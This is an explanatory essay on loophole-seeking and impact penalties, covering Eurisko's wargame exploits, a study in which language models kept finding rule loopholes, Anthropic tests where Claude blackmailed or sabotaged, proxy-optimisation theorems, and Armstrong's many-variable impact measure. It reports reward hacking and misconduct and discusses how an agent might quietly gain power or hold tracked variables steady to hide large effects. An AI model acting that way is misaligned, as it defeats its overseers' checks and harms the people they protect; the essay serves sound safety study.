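In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet for a national tournament of a naval wargame set in the future. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run a computer model and also concluded that about 20 such ships was best. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons.

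Some of Eurisko's designs made sense only under the exact wording of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The organisers then changed the rules. In a draft of the changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed abolishing repairs, giving attackers a small chance against ships that had been impossible to hit, and removing the benefit of weapons fitted only to exploit the damage rules. Eurisko's fleet had used repairs, unhittable ships and weapons of this kind, although Housman discusses players in general and doesn't mention Eurisko.

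Eurisko won again in 1982. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the organisers published the final rules only a week or so beforehand, and after the second win they asked Lenat not to return.

The 1981 rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers' rule changes made the swap slower, but Lenat says in a companion article that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One loophole was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the agility of the rest of the fleet.

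The organisers patched a rich set of rules and the search found new ways to exploit them, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. But the winning strategy of 1982 was not the one nearest to that of 1981. Most ships in the second fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the first fleet. A more general lesson did carry over from the first year, that the best designs are nearly but not quite extreme.

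Eurisko also had a lot of help from Lenat, who read its results each morning, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He credits himself with about 60% of the 1981 win. Eurisko did what Lenat wanted, which was to win, and the game defined winning exactly. Only the organisers, who had hoped for a different sort of fleet, had left part of what they wanted out of the rules.

### Patching for a hundred rounds

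In a more recent experiment, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) put language models in a similar position. They used reinforcement learning to train the models in simulated rule systems, some reconstructed from real regulations without their later amendments. The models earned points for good outcomes under the rules, and nobody told them to look for loopholes. Whenever a model found a plan that followed the rules but defeated their purpose, the system added a rule against it.

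In five of these environments, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, so the patches reduced what the model could gain. But the model kept finding loopholes throughout, between 12 and 65 per environment. Many patches addressed the wording of a plan but not the mechanism that made it work, so later plans could use the same mechanism and still comply with the patch.

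Liu and colleagues also multiplied the existing penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but the share of known loopholes it eventually found barely changed. One would expect that result if the successful plans mostly avoided the penalised outcomes, since multiplying a penalty of zero has no effect.

The experiment is still a simplification. Another language model simulated the consequences, and the training gave extra reward for beating the previous best score, which encourages exploration. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage. The tendency also appears outside simulations of regulation. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds that current AI agents often look for another way to cheat when developers close one.

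### Does the argument apply only to explicit objectives?

In a comment under Yudkowsky's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the reasoning but doubts that anyone will build the kind of system it describes. An AI that maximises X, with an ad hoc penalty for some of the bad ways to get X, looks "totally doomed" to him. He argues that if people can't define what they want, they should build a system that doesn't maximise a directly defined goal. He adds that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may expect advanced systems to work differently.

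In his reply, Yudkowsky traces the disagreement to whether advanced agents will be consequentialists or otherwise maximise something over a rich space of options. He thinks they will. He expects Christiano to answer that approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly, are different. Yudkowsky bets that these agents would also maximise over a rich space once someone worked out their design in more detail. In that case, harms that the overseer fails to notice would have the same role as untracked variables.

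Neither Christiano's position nor Yudkowsky's offers much support for an impact penalty with gaps in its list of variables. Christiano expects people to abandon explicit objectives with a penalty subtracted, such as U = u − μR. Yudkowsky would rather have AIs choose from conservative categories of approved strategies than from everything that isn't prohibited.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

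Armstrong asks whether an AI could treat patches as examples and learn the general rule behind them. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It breaks a blue one, then a red one, and each time the owner adds that colour to the ban. The robot would do better to infer that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hopes an AI might generalise much further, and work out from rules such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children. In the example with 19 harmful variants, this kind of learning would amount to one very broad patch.

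One commenter on the post is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Someone points out in reply that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" will often be the simplest explanation of everything the AI has observed.

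Hidden effects raise the same difficulty. Designers add the river to the list after they notice the pollution, and the woods after they notice the pit. "Avoid damaging the environment" fits both examples, but so does "avoid damage that the designers notice", and the second rule permits the effects they are likely to miss. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with this old post, but didn't say which part he had given up.

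Research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers some evidence on how far such lessons generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It behaved badly in 22% of cases on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced very similar temptations and never gave in, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

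A dataset much less similar to the test did equally well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never under temptation. This dataset also produced the best overall result on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out audit measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it removes the symptom a test would have detected but leaves most of the underlying problem in place.

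These results are a partly encouraging answer to Armstrong's question. Examples of good conduct generalised poorly on their own, but much better when the training also conveyed the reasons for it. However, the experiments shaped a language model's dispositions, and none involved an explicit impact penalty. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in training environments that encourage it. An agent trained to maximise u − μR is in such an environment whenever a shortcut raises its score through effects the penalty doesn't track.

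## When an omitted variable is driven to an extreme

An agent that gains by changing an untracked variable a little can often gain more by changing it a lot. If the workshop agent saves time by pouring one can of solvent into the pit in the woods, it saves more by pouring in every can, and its score gives it no reason to stop. So even when we know that an agent will turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, we still need to know how much it will change the variable.

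The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system that optimises a function of n variables where the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and not what he wanted.

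The word "often" matters in Russell's remark, because an objective that ignores a variable gives an agent no direct reason to move it. The agent pushes the variable to an extreme only if moving it helps with one of the k variables in the objective, and keeps helping however far the variable has already moved.

### Stated and unstated objectives

Armstrong discusses the remark using the example of a car that has to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The stated objective is travel time, but people also want the car to stay under a maximum speed, accelerate tolerably, obey traffic rules, and keep the passengers and everyone else alive. These objectives go unstated because they are complicated, or because nobody thinks to mention them to a driver.

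Omitting a variable does little harm in ordinary conditions. Some unstated objectives are correlated with a stated one. For example, a person whose heart is beating is usually alive and reasonably healthy. Other unstated objectives hardly vary. A car might learn from thousands of airport trips in which no driver killed a passenger, so the passengers' survival never affected the score. Strong optimisation takes the car outside these conditions, and the further it goes, the less reliable the old correlations become.

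Armstrong sees reduced impact as one way to preserve unstated objectives. If the AI keeps its environment typical, the unstated objectives that are normally constant will stay constant, and the rest will stay correlated with the stated ones. But an impact penalty only keeps the tracked variables close to their baseline values, so this protection is weakest for the variables that nobody listed.

A more modest goal might also seem to help. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Armstrong imagines an AI that makes widgets. It can use conventional methods, make them more efficient, invent new ones, dominate the world's widget industry, or take over the world and devote everything to widgets. Taking over the world is attractive if the AI wants as many widgets as possible, but if it needs only 15, conventional production looks sufficient. Armstrong's general rule is that an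 AI benefits more from controlling the world when the values it has to reach are more unusual.

Even a target of 15 can reward a lot of control, because production varies. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score of any plan is then

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The second term is zero if the plan produces 15 widgets on average, but the first is zero only if output never varies. Suppose conventional production averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2, for an expected score of −4. The AI could cut the standard deviation to 0.5 by building spare capacity and taking control of its suppliers, which would raise the expected score to −0.25 with the same average output. Armstrong thinks the AI could go as far as removing anyone who might get in the way of making output more certain. That could be most people, since few nations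 would tolerate an AI that limits their power.

The AI gains only certainty, as with the drastic plan that fills a cauldron slightly more reliably. It drives the variance of its output extremely low, and everything it does to the suppliers and the people serves that purpose.

### A world with a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's claim in a simple model. People care about L attributes of the world, and the value of a state s to them, V(s), increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum bᵢ. A state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where c is a cost function that also increases with every attribute. Once c(s) reaches 0, more of one attribute means less of another.

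People can't write down all L attributes, so they give the agent a proxy score that depends on only J of them. The agent moves the world through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it if there is no maximum. The model assumes nothing else about the sequence of states.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

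Suppose that every attribute has a minimum of 0 and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.5 each, for a total value of 17. These starting values are invented. The system could raise revenue and engagement together. The squares of the four values initially add up to 92.5, which is below the limit, so at first it can do this without lowering diversity or well-being. Once it reaches the limit, it lowers both equally to make further gains.

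| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 17 |
| 2.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.9 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 17 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Value peaks at 20, the most that the limit allows. The agent continues past that point because the proxy is still rising, and people lose almost 3 points of value while the proxy gains its last 0.4 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same kind of rise and fall. They also try every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

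The bottom row illustrates their first theorem, which applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose well-being were still at 1 in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the limit to increase revenue. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final. The argument doesn't depend on how much people value well-being.

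The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. If well-being could never fall below 4.9, driving it to its minimum would leave it almost exactly where people would want it.

### How large the loss can be

The second theorem concerns the size of the loss. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows what this size depends on. People care about happiness x and beauty y, the value of a state is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The world starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6. If both attributes have a minimum of 0, an agent that maximizes the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so the value falls to about 4.25.

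Suppose beauty could instead fall to −10. The agent would push it there to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the value would be about −5.7. With a minimum of −100, the value would be about −95.7. The gain in x is never more than 0.08, while the loss grows as fast as the minimum falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for this is that, for every level of value v, the set of possible states worth at least v (those with c(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v) is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or worse than v. Their theorem says this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following guarantee. For every v, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold such that, if the minimum of k lies below it, optimising the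 proxy eventually brings the value down to v or less.

The condition tends to hold when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it divided by what that little more costs:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)

They prove that the condition holds if each sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as its attribute grows, V and c are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number. The condition can fail if trading one attribute for another remains worthwhile no matter how much has already been traded. Neth gives an example with the limit x + y ≤ 5, where the value to people is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Giving up a unit of x makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so an agent that maximizes only y also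 maximizes the value to people.

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to show that optimising a proxy does harm in the actual world, because the theorem depends on how low the minimum is. If the world with the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 starts at (2, 2), worth 4, and beauty can't fall below 0, the agent ends at a state worth 4.25, so people are slightly better off even though the condition holds. The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a worst possible level of value, and an agent can ruin something people care about even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

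Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state that is best for people has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The first theorem then implies that if the world settles into a state as the agent optimises the proxy, that state is not among the best ones. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible wherever the present state is at least somewhat well rounded.

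The recommendation system satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state has all four attributes at 5. It narrowly fails Actual Balance, because a state with no well-being can have the other three attributes at about 5.8 each, for a value of 17.3, slightly more than the starting value of 17. The agent still lowers the value to 14.1, because it also reduces diversity to zero. So a loss can occur without Actual Balance, although Actual Balance guarantees one.

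### Holding the omitted attributes still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, an idealised form of impact avoidance in which the agent pursues the proxy but must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy values the included attributes as people would when the omitted ones are fixed at those values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people. The recommendation system would then stop in the second row of the table, at 18.6. This is below the maximum of 20, which would require giving up some diversity and well-being.

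This result assumes the agent can identify and hold constant every attribute people care about, even though the proxy was incomplete because nobody could list them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large, unknown set of attributes. In impact-penalty terms, the guarantee holds only if no untracked variable matters.

Suppose instead that the designers thought of diversity but not well-being. The task score is still revenue plus engagement, and a penalty keeps diversity at its starting value.

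| Held at its starting value | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity | 5.4 | 6.5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Diversity and well-being | 2.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Tracking diversity prevents most of the loss, but well-being still falls to 0. If the penalty is μ points for each unit of diversity lost, any μ above about 1.2 keeps diversity at 6.5, but no μ protects well-being. The total of 17.2 may overstate how good the outcome is, because a simple sum lets revenue make up for the complete loss of well-being. The result also depends on the starting point. If revenue and engagement start at 3 and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 18, holding only diversity steady gives 17.3, which is worse than leaving the system alone.

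Tracking one attribute can also force a larger change in another. If the agent has to raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, it could do so by lowering diversity and well-being to 5 each. If diversity has to stay at 6.5, well-being must fall to 2.8 or lower.

The first theorem's reasoning therefore applies to an untracked variable that affects neither the task score nor the penalty, if the agent can sacrifice it for something that raises the score. Several other premises of the model don't carry over as easily.

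The model has no ceiling on the proxy, so the agent can always use whatever it frees up to raise its score. An impact penalty normally comes with a ceiling on the task score. If the combined score for revenue and engagement had a ceiling of 5.5 points, the agent could reach it without taking anything from diversity or well-being. With a ceiling of 10, it would have to take something from at least one of them.

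In the model, all the attributes also compete for one limited resource, but many variables in the real world are irrelevant to a task. A cleaning agent has nothing to gain from changing the water level of a distant lake, so it will leave the lake alone even though nobody tracks it. Other variables help the agent with its task. An agent running a factory that needs healthy workers has a reason to protect their health, at least as far as it affects output.

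The model also lets the agent lower one attribute without changing any other, as long as the world stays within the limit. Real variables affect one another. For example, pollution in a river that the measure does not track may raise the price of fish, which it does track, and the penalty then discourages the agent from polluting the river.

Both theorems describe what happens once optimisation is complete, and neither gives a rate. Neth notes that we can't infer anything about the short run from long-run results unless we assume more about the route. An agent too weak to get past the third row of the table showing the system's route would leave people better off, but it could do harm after an upgrade even if its objective stayed the same.

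### Changing the proxy along the way

The other remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, people look at the states so far and either send a new proxy or switch the agent off.

In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a reckless agent could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute between two checks for a tiny gain in an included one. Only switching the agent off immediately would rule that out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an attribute without using everything this frees up to increase the proxy.

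With an efficient agent, people should choose the attributes with the highest current sensitivities for the proxy. A small enough increase in the proxy is then guaranteed to be an improvement. In the recommendation system, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). This starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy works at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal at 0.1. Increasing the same proxy further does harm, so people should stop the agent at that point.

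Combining the two remedies works even better in theory. At each check, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the agent holds the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to a state that is best for people if V is concave and c is convex. For the efficient agent, their guarantee also requires that the agent change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and they stress that the agent must not interfere with people's ability to adjust the proxy.

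Neth objects that this strategy requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, which depends on the true value function. People used a proxy because they couldn't measure these things. A less demanding strategy is to optimise the best proxy available until value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. This requires people to know only whether value is rising or falling.

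It can be hard to tell when an agent has started to reduce value. Harm may be delayed, and Neth adds that value may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster. The choice of baseline also matters. In the recommendation system, value starts to fall when the proxy reaches 10, but someone who compares the present only with the start won't notice a loss until the proxy passes 13.8, close to its maximum of 14.1. If nobody measures well-being, people might see revenue and engagement improve throughout.

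### When the proxy omits nothing

Making the list complete would not fix every proxy. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only what Neth calls subset proxies, which leave out some of the attributes that matter. A proxy might instead include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding up x and y when people value them at different rates. Or it might use something that merely correlates with what people care about.

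*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that omit no variables. It considers researchers who train an agent until its values are close enough to human values by some test, then let it optimise the world. The paper calls the agent's value function catastrophic if unlimited optimisation brings expected human value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimisation method. The function is η-catastrophic if optimisation brings expected human value down to η or less.

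In their first setting, the world has a finite number N of states, and people and the agent each rate every state from 0 to 1. The test guarantees that the two ratings differ in at most a fraction β of the states. If people don't rate all states equally and give no state a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/N. One wrong rating is enough, because the agent may give the worst state a 1 and rate everything else correctly. If people rate m states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, because the agent then has to misjudge all the perfect states as well as the worst one.

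Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

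The agent agrees with people about three of the four states but still causes the crash. If people rated the first state 1.0, this one error would no longer make a crash certain, because the agent would be indifferent between the best state and the worst. A larger junction makes the test much harder to pass safely. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and a single error among them is still enough to make a crash certain if people consider none of them perfect.

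The second setting is a bounded world with continuously varying states. A proxy passes the test if the probability that its ratings differ from the human ratings by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however small α and β are. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the human ratings at the worst state. The spike can be narrow enough to escape any such test, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser still ends up on it.

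The third setting in Cross and colleagues is closest to the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Human value is a continuous function of n attributes and is strictly increasing in every one. The agent's value function has the same two properties and uses the same attributes, so it can differ from the human one only in how it trades one attribute for another. They call such a function a tradeoff proxy.

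Their theorem assumes that the set S of feasible attribute combinations is bounded. A combination in S or on its edge belongs to the frontier if no other such combination is at least as high on every attribute and higher on one. According to the theorem, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if the frontier contains a combination whose value to people is η or less. The agent always ends up on or near the frontier because it takes every opportunity to improve one attribute without reducing another, but some tradeoff proxy will lead it to the part of the frontier that people like least.

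Cross and colleagues describe an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but reduce the number of meals. At one end of the frontier, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. This outcome is optimal under some tradeoff proxy, even though the proxy always increases with satisfaction.

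Suppose the agent in the recommendation system values all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others. Revenue ends at almost 10 and the others at 0.1 each, for a total value of about 10.3. This is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being but weighting revenue and engagement correctly, which gives 14.1. The lowest value on the frontier is 10, when everything goes to revenue, so no tradeoff proxy can lead to an outcome below 10.

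A total catastrophe, with human value at the lowest feasible level, requires an unusual set S. For a bounded S, some pair of human and agent value functions produces this result if and only if S or its edge contains a combination that is incomparable with every other, meaning that every other combination is higher on at least one attribute and lower on at least one. Cross and colleagues consider such sets possible but not very natural. The recommendation system's set has no such combination, because the state with all four attributes at 0 is worse in every respect than a state with all four at 1.

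These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues note that the narrow spike is not a natural function, and they expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned if the test were strict. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick an action from the best few per cent instead of always taking the top one.

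The attribute theorem doesn't apply directly to an impact penalty, because a tradeoff proxy always rewards more of every attribute, whereas a penalty is lowest when the tracked variables stay at their baseline values. But the designers still have to set weights, as they did for toxic waste at the chemical plant. Suppose that the recommendation system has to hold diversity at 6.5 and loses 0.2 points for each unit of well-being it sacrifices. Even though well-being is now tracked, the agent still lowers it from 6.5 to about 1.1. The agent leaves it alone only if the penalty is more than about 2.3 points per unit lost. Any weight above that works, so the designers don't have to know the right exchange rate. But the agent then won't give up any well-being, even where people would welcome the trade, and the value stays at 18.6 instead of rising towards 20.

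## Whether tracking billions of variables would leave no room for hidden effects

The right weight protects well-being only if the measure tracks well-being, and designers can't list everything people care about. Stuart Armstrong's proposal avoids the need for such a list by tracking an enormous number of ordinary quantities, most of which nobody values, in the hope that an agent can't do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

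### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong suggested in a 2012 post tracking the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, the ticket prices of travelling circuses and the pesticide used on strawberries. Armstrong and Levinstein later called the approach "twenty billion questions". Their examples included the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices in Shanghai, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter.

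The name recalls the parlour game in which twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing from about a million. Three hundred yes-or-no variables would divide the possible worlds into about 10⁹⁰ cells, more than there are particles in the observable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the variables as the walls of a box that contains the world without the AI. Each new variable adds walls. The AI has to stay inside the box, and the designers hope that everything inside it is safe.

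In the comments under the 2012 post, Armstrong contrasted this with wording a wish. Armstrong was certain of finding a loophole in any wish for immortality, because nobody can spell out what "life" means. The iron content of the atmosphere is much easier to define, and a slightly wrong definition does little harm if it still describes something a misbehaving AI would change. Designers could list thousands of such variables without knowing how the AI might misbehave.

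The argument rests on four claims, although Armstrong doesn't set it out this way:

1. A large effect disturbs many ordinary quantities.
2. The agent can't hold all of these quantities near their baseline values and still gain from its plan.
3. Each added variable makes it much harder to find a harmful plan that disturbs none of them.
4. Because the task score has a ceiling, evading the penalty gains the agent too little to be worth the risk.

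### Do large effects disturb ordinary quantities?

The claim is most plausible for a takeover. An AI that wants to turn the Earth into paperclips needs enough metal, energy and land to affect prices and power consumption all over the world. The penalty uses the agent's forecasts, so a disturbance the agent expects in twenty years counts against the plan now, if the comparison extends that far. Even tracking the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io might help, because an AI that planned to dismantle the outer solar system would foresee a change in it.

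Naiff and Goel defend the use of variables that people don't value in themselves. They call such a variable a proxy if a significant change in it implies a significant change in something people do care about. By analogy, they argue that we would call the disappearance of the moon a high impact even if we didn't care about the moon itself, because it would affect so many things we do care about.

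This condition guarantees that tracking the moon won't cause false alarms. To rule out hidden effects, designers need the converse, that whenever something people care about changes a lot, at least one tracked variable changes too. Tracking the moon alone doesn't satisfy this, because an agent could destroy a city without affecting the moon. No single proxy is likely to satisfy it, so designers have to hope that a very long list of proxies does so collectively.

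This hope is less plausible for smaller harms. When the workshop agent pours solvent into the pit in the woods, it has no foreseeable effect on Io, Dhaka or Shanghai. The billions of variables might happen to include the quality of the nearby town's well water, but then the protection comes from tracking that particular variable. Other harms hardly change physical or economic quantities. Suppose an agent secretly reads a million people's private messages to help with a task. Every price, temperature and death rate might stay the same, yet most people would consider this a large effect.

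Armstrong and Levinstein are mainly concerned with AI takeovers. Their most ambitious aim is to track enough detail that the AI can't have a large impact without disrupting most of the variables. They also state a weaker requirement, that the AI shouldn't be able to gain great power without disrupting some of them. The weaker requirement is more plausible, but it doesn't protect against harms that require little power.

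### Could the agent hold the variables in place?

Armstrong conceded that an AI that took over the cosmos could keep GDP where it would otherwise have been. He thought it more plausible that the AI would control the source of its GDP data. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to catch the AI while it is still gathering power.

This assumes that the agent can't become powerful quietly. An agent would struggle to acquire factories or an army without affecting any markets. But stolen passwords, new skills and extra copies of a program might leave far fewer traces, and an agent could collect them and later use them to keep the tracked variables steady.

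A list of variables has one advantage over a penalty on the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel point out that a change to the listed variables counts the same whether the agent or a subagent causes it. They accept that more power would still make the agent better at causing large effects under the penalty, but think this is less of a problem for a list of variables than for measures based on which states the agent can reach.

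Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a stronger objection in the comments under the 2012 post. An AI told to keep the tracked variables near the baseline has a reason to take control of the world, because that would let it keep them there. Yudkowsky predicted that it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the accidental consequences of its existence.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI whether a certain computer program will ever halt. The AI answers "yes", and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. The AI is offsetting the effect of its answer, and the machinery it needs to do so would be an enormous hidden effect if it changed none of the tracked variables. Tracking more variables could even increase the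 agent's incentive to seize control, because it would have more to stabilise.

Paul Christiano, who replied first, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the general approach but thought this criticism failed. Because the AI can always do nothing, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1 if the task score lies between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore rules out nanotechnology if a massive deployment reliably incurs a penalty of at least 1 and some useful action has a penalty smaller than the task score it gains. Christiano thought this was achievable for an AI in a sealed box, with a penalty that covers only effects outside the box over the next hour, but he was more doubtful that it could work for an AI with wider tasks.

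Christiano's reply answers the objection that a huge penalty must lead to huge interventions, but it does not settle whether the nanotechnology would show up in the tracked variables.

Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's scenario works only if none of the tracked variables registers the nanotechnology and the penalty averages the deviations. In an average over a million variables, a large change in one hardly matters. He compared such a penalty to a guard who reports that all the cameras show no intruder, except for camera 5, which is broken for some reason. He argued that the penalty should instead treat two worlds as entirely different if they differ in even one variable.

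For the same reason, Armstrong wanted the penalty to use the largest deviation at any moment. Otherwise the AI could seize the world and reverse the changes afterwards. A commenter on *reduced impact ai no back channels*, a later post on the same theme, suggests that if the comparison took place only at the end of fifty years, a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting things back.

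If the agent must look normal at every moment, it can't disturb the tracked variables and restore them later. But it can still hide a large effect if it keeps those variables steady throughout, and Armstrong admitted that the scheme offers no protection against "some types of miracle science".

### How quickly evasion gets harder

Armstrong and Levinstein expect evasion to get harder "fairly rapidly" as the number of tracked variables grows, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

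Suppose that a harmful plan disturbs each tracked variable with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The probability that it disturbs none of N variables is 0.999ᴺ. With 10,000 variables, this is about 0.000045, so designers who tried out one harmful plan would almost certainly see it penalised. But an agent that searches through a billion such plans can expect to find about 45,000 that disturb none of the variables.

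| Tracked variables | Probability that one plan escapes | Expected escapes among a billion plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 368 million |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 45,000 |
| 20,700 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 30,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0001 |

In general, if p is the probability of disturbing each variable and M is the number of harmful plans, the expected number of escapes falls to one at about

N = ln(M) / p

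If the plans are also independent of one another, an expected number of one escaping plan still leaves a 63% chance that at least one escapes. Tracking another 4,600 variables would reduce the expected number to 0.01.

The number of variables needed grows with the logarithm of the number of plans searched, so the designers need only about 6,900 more if the agent searches a thousand times as many plans. A billion variables would be enough for any search of up to about 10⁴³⁴⁵⁰⁰ plans. An agent can have even more plans than that available, because plans consist of many steps. If it chooses among ten options every minute for a year, it has 10⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰ plans. No agent could examine so many one at a time, so it would have to work out where the exceptions are likely to be.

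### Blind spots that variables share

All of this assumes that the variables are independent, so that even if a plan leaves 9,999 of them alone, the chance that it disturbs the next one is still 0.001. But real variables are correlated. For example, the closing prices in Shanghai and Shenzhen usually move together, so a plan that leaves one alone will probably leave the other alone too.

The independence assumption can fail in several ways. In one case, the variables come in groups of 100 that always move together. In another, plans differ in how much they disturb. A tenth of them disturb each variable with probability only 0.0001, and the rest do so with probability 0.0011, which keeps the average at 0.001. In the last case, one harmful plan in a million works entirely through things that no variable on the list reflects. The expected number of escapes among a billion plans is then as follows:

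| Assumption | 10,000 variables | 20,700 variables | 1 million variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 45,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Groups of 100 move together | 905 million | 813 million | 45,000 |
| A tenth of plans disturb little | 37 million | 13 million | 0 |
| One plan in a million disturbs nothing | 46,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

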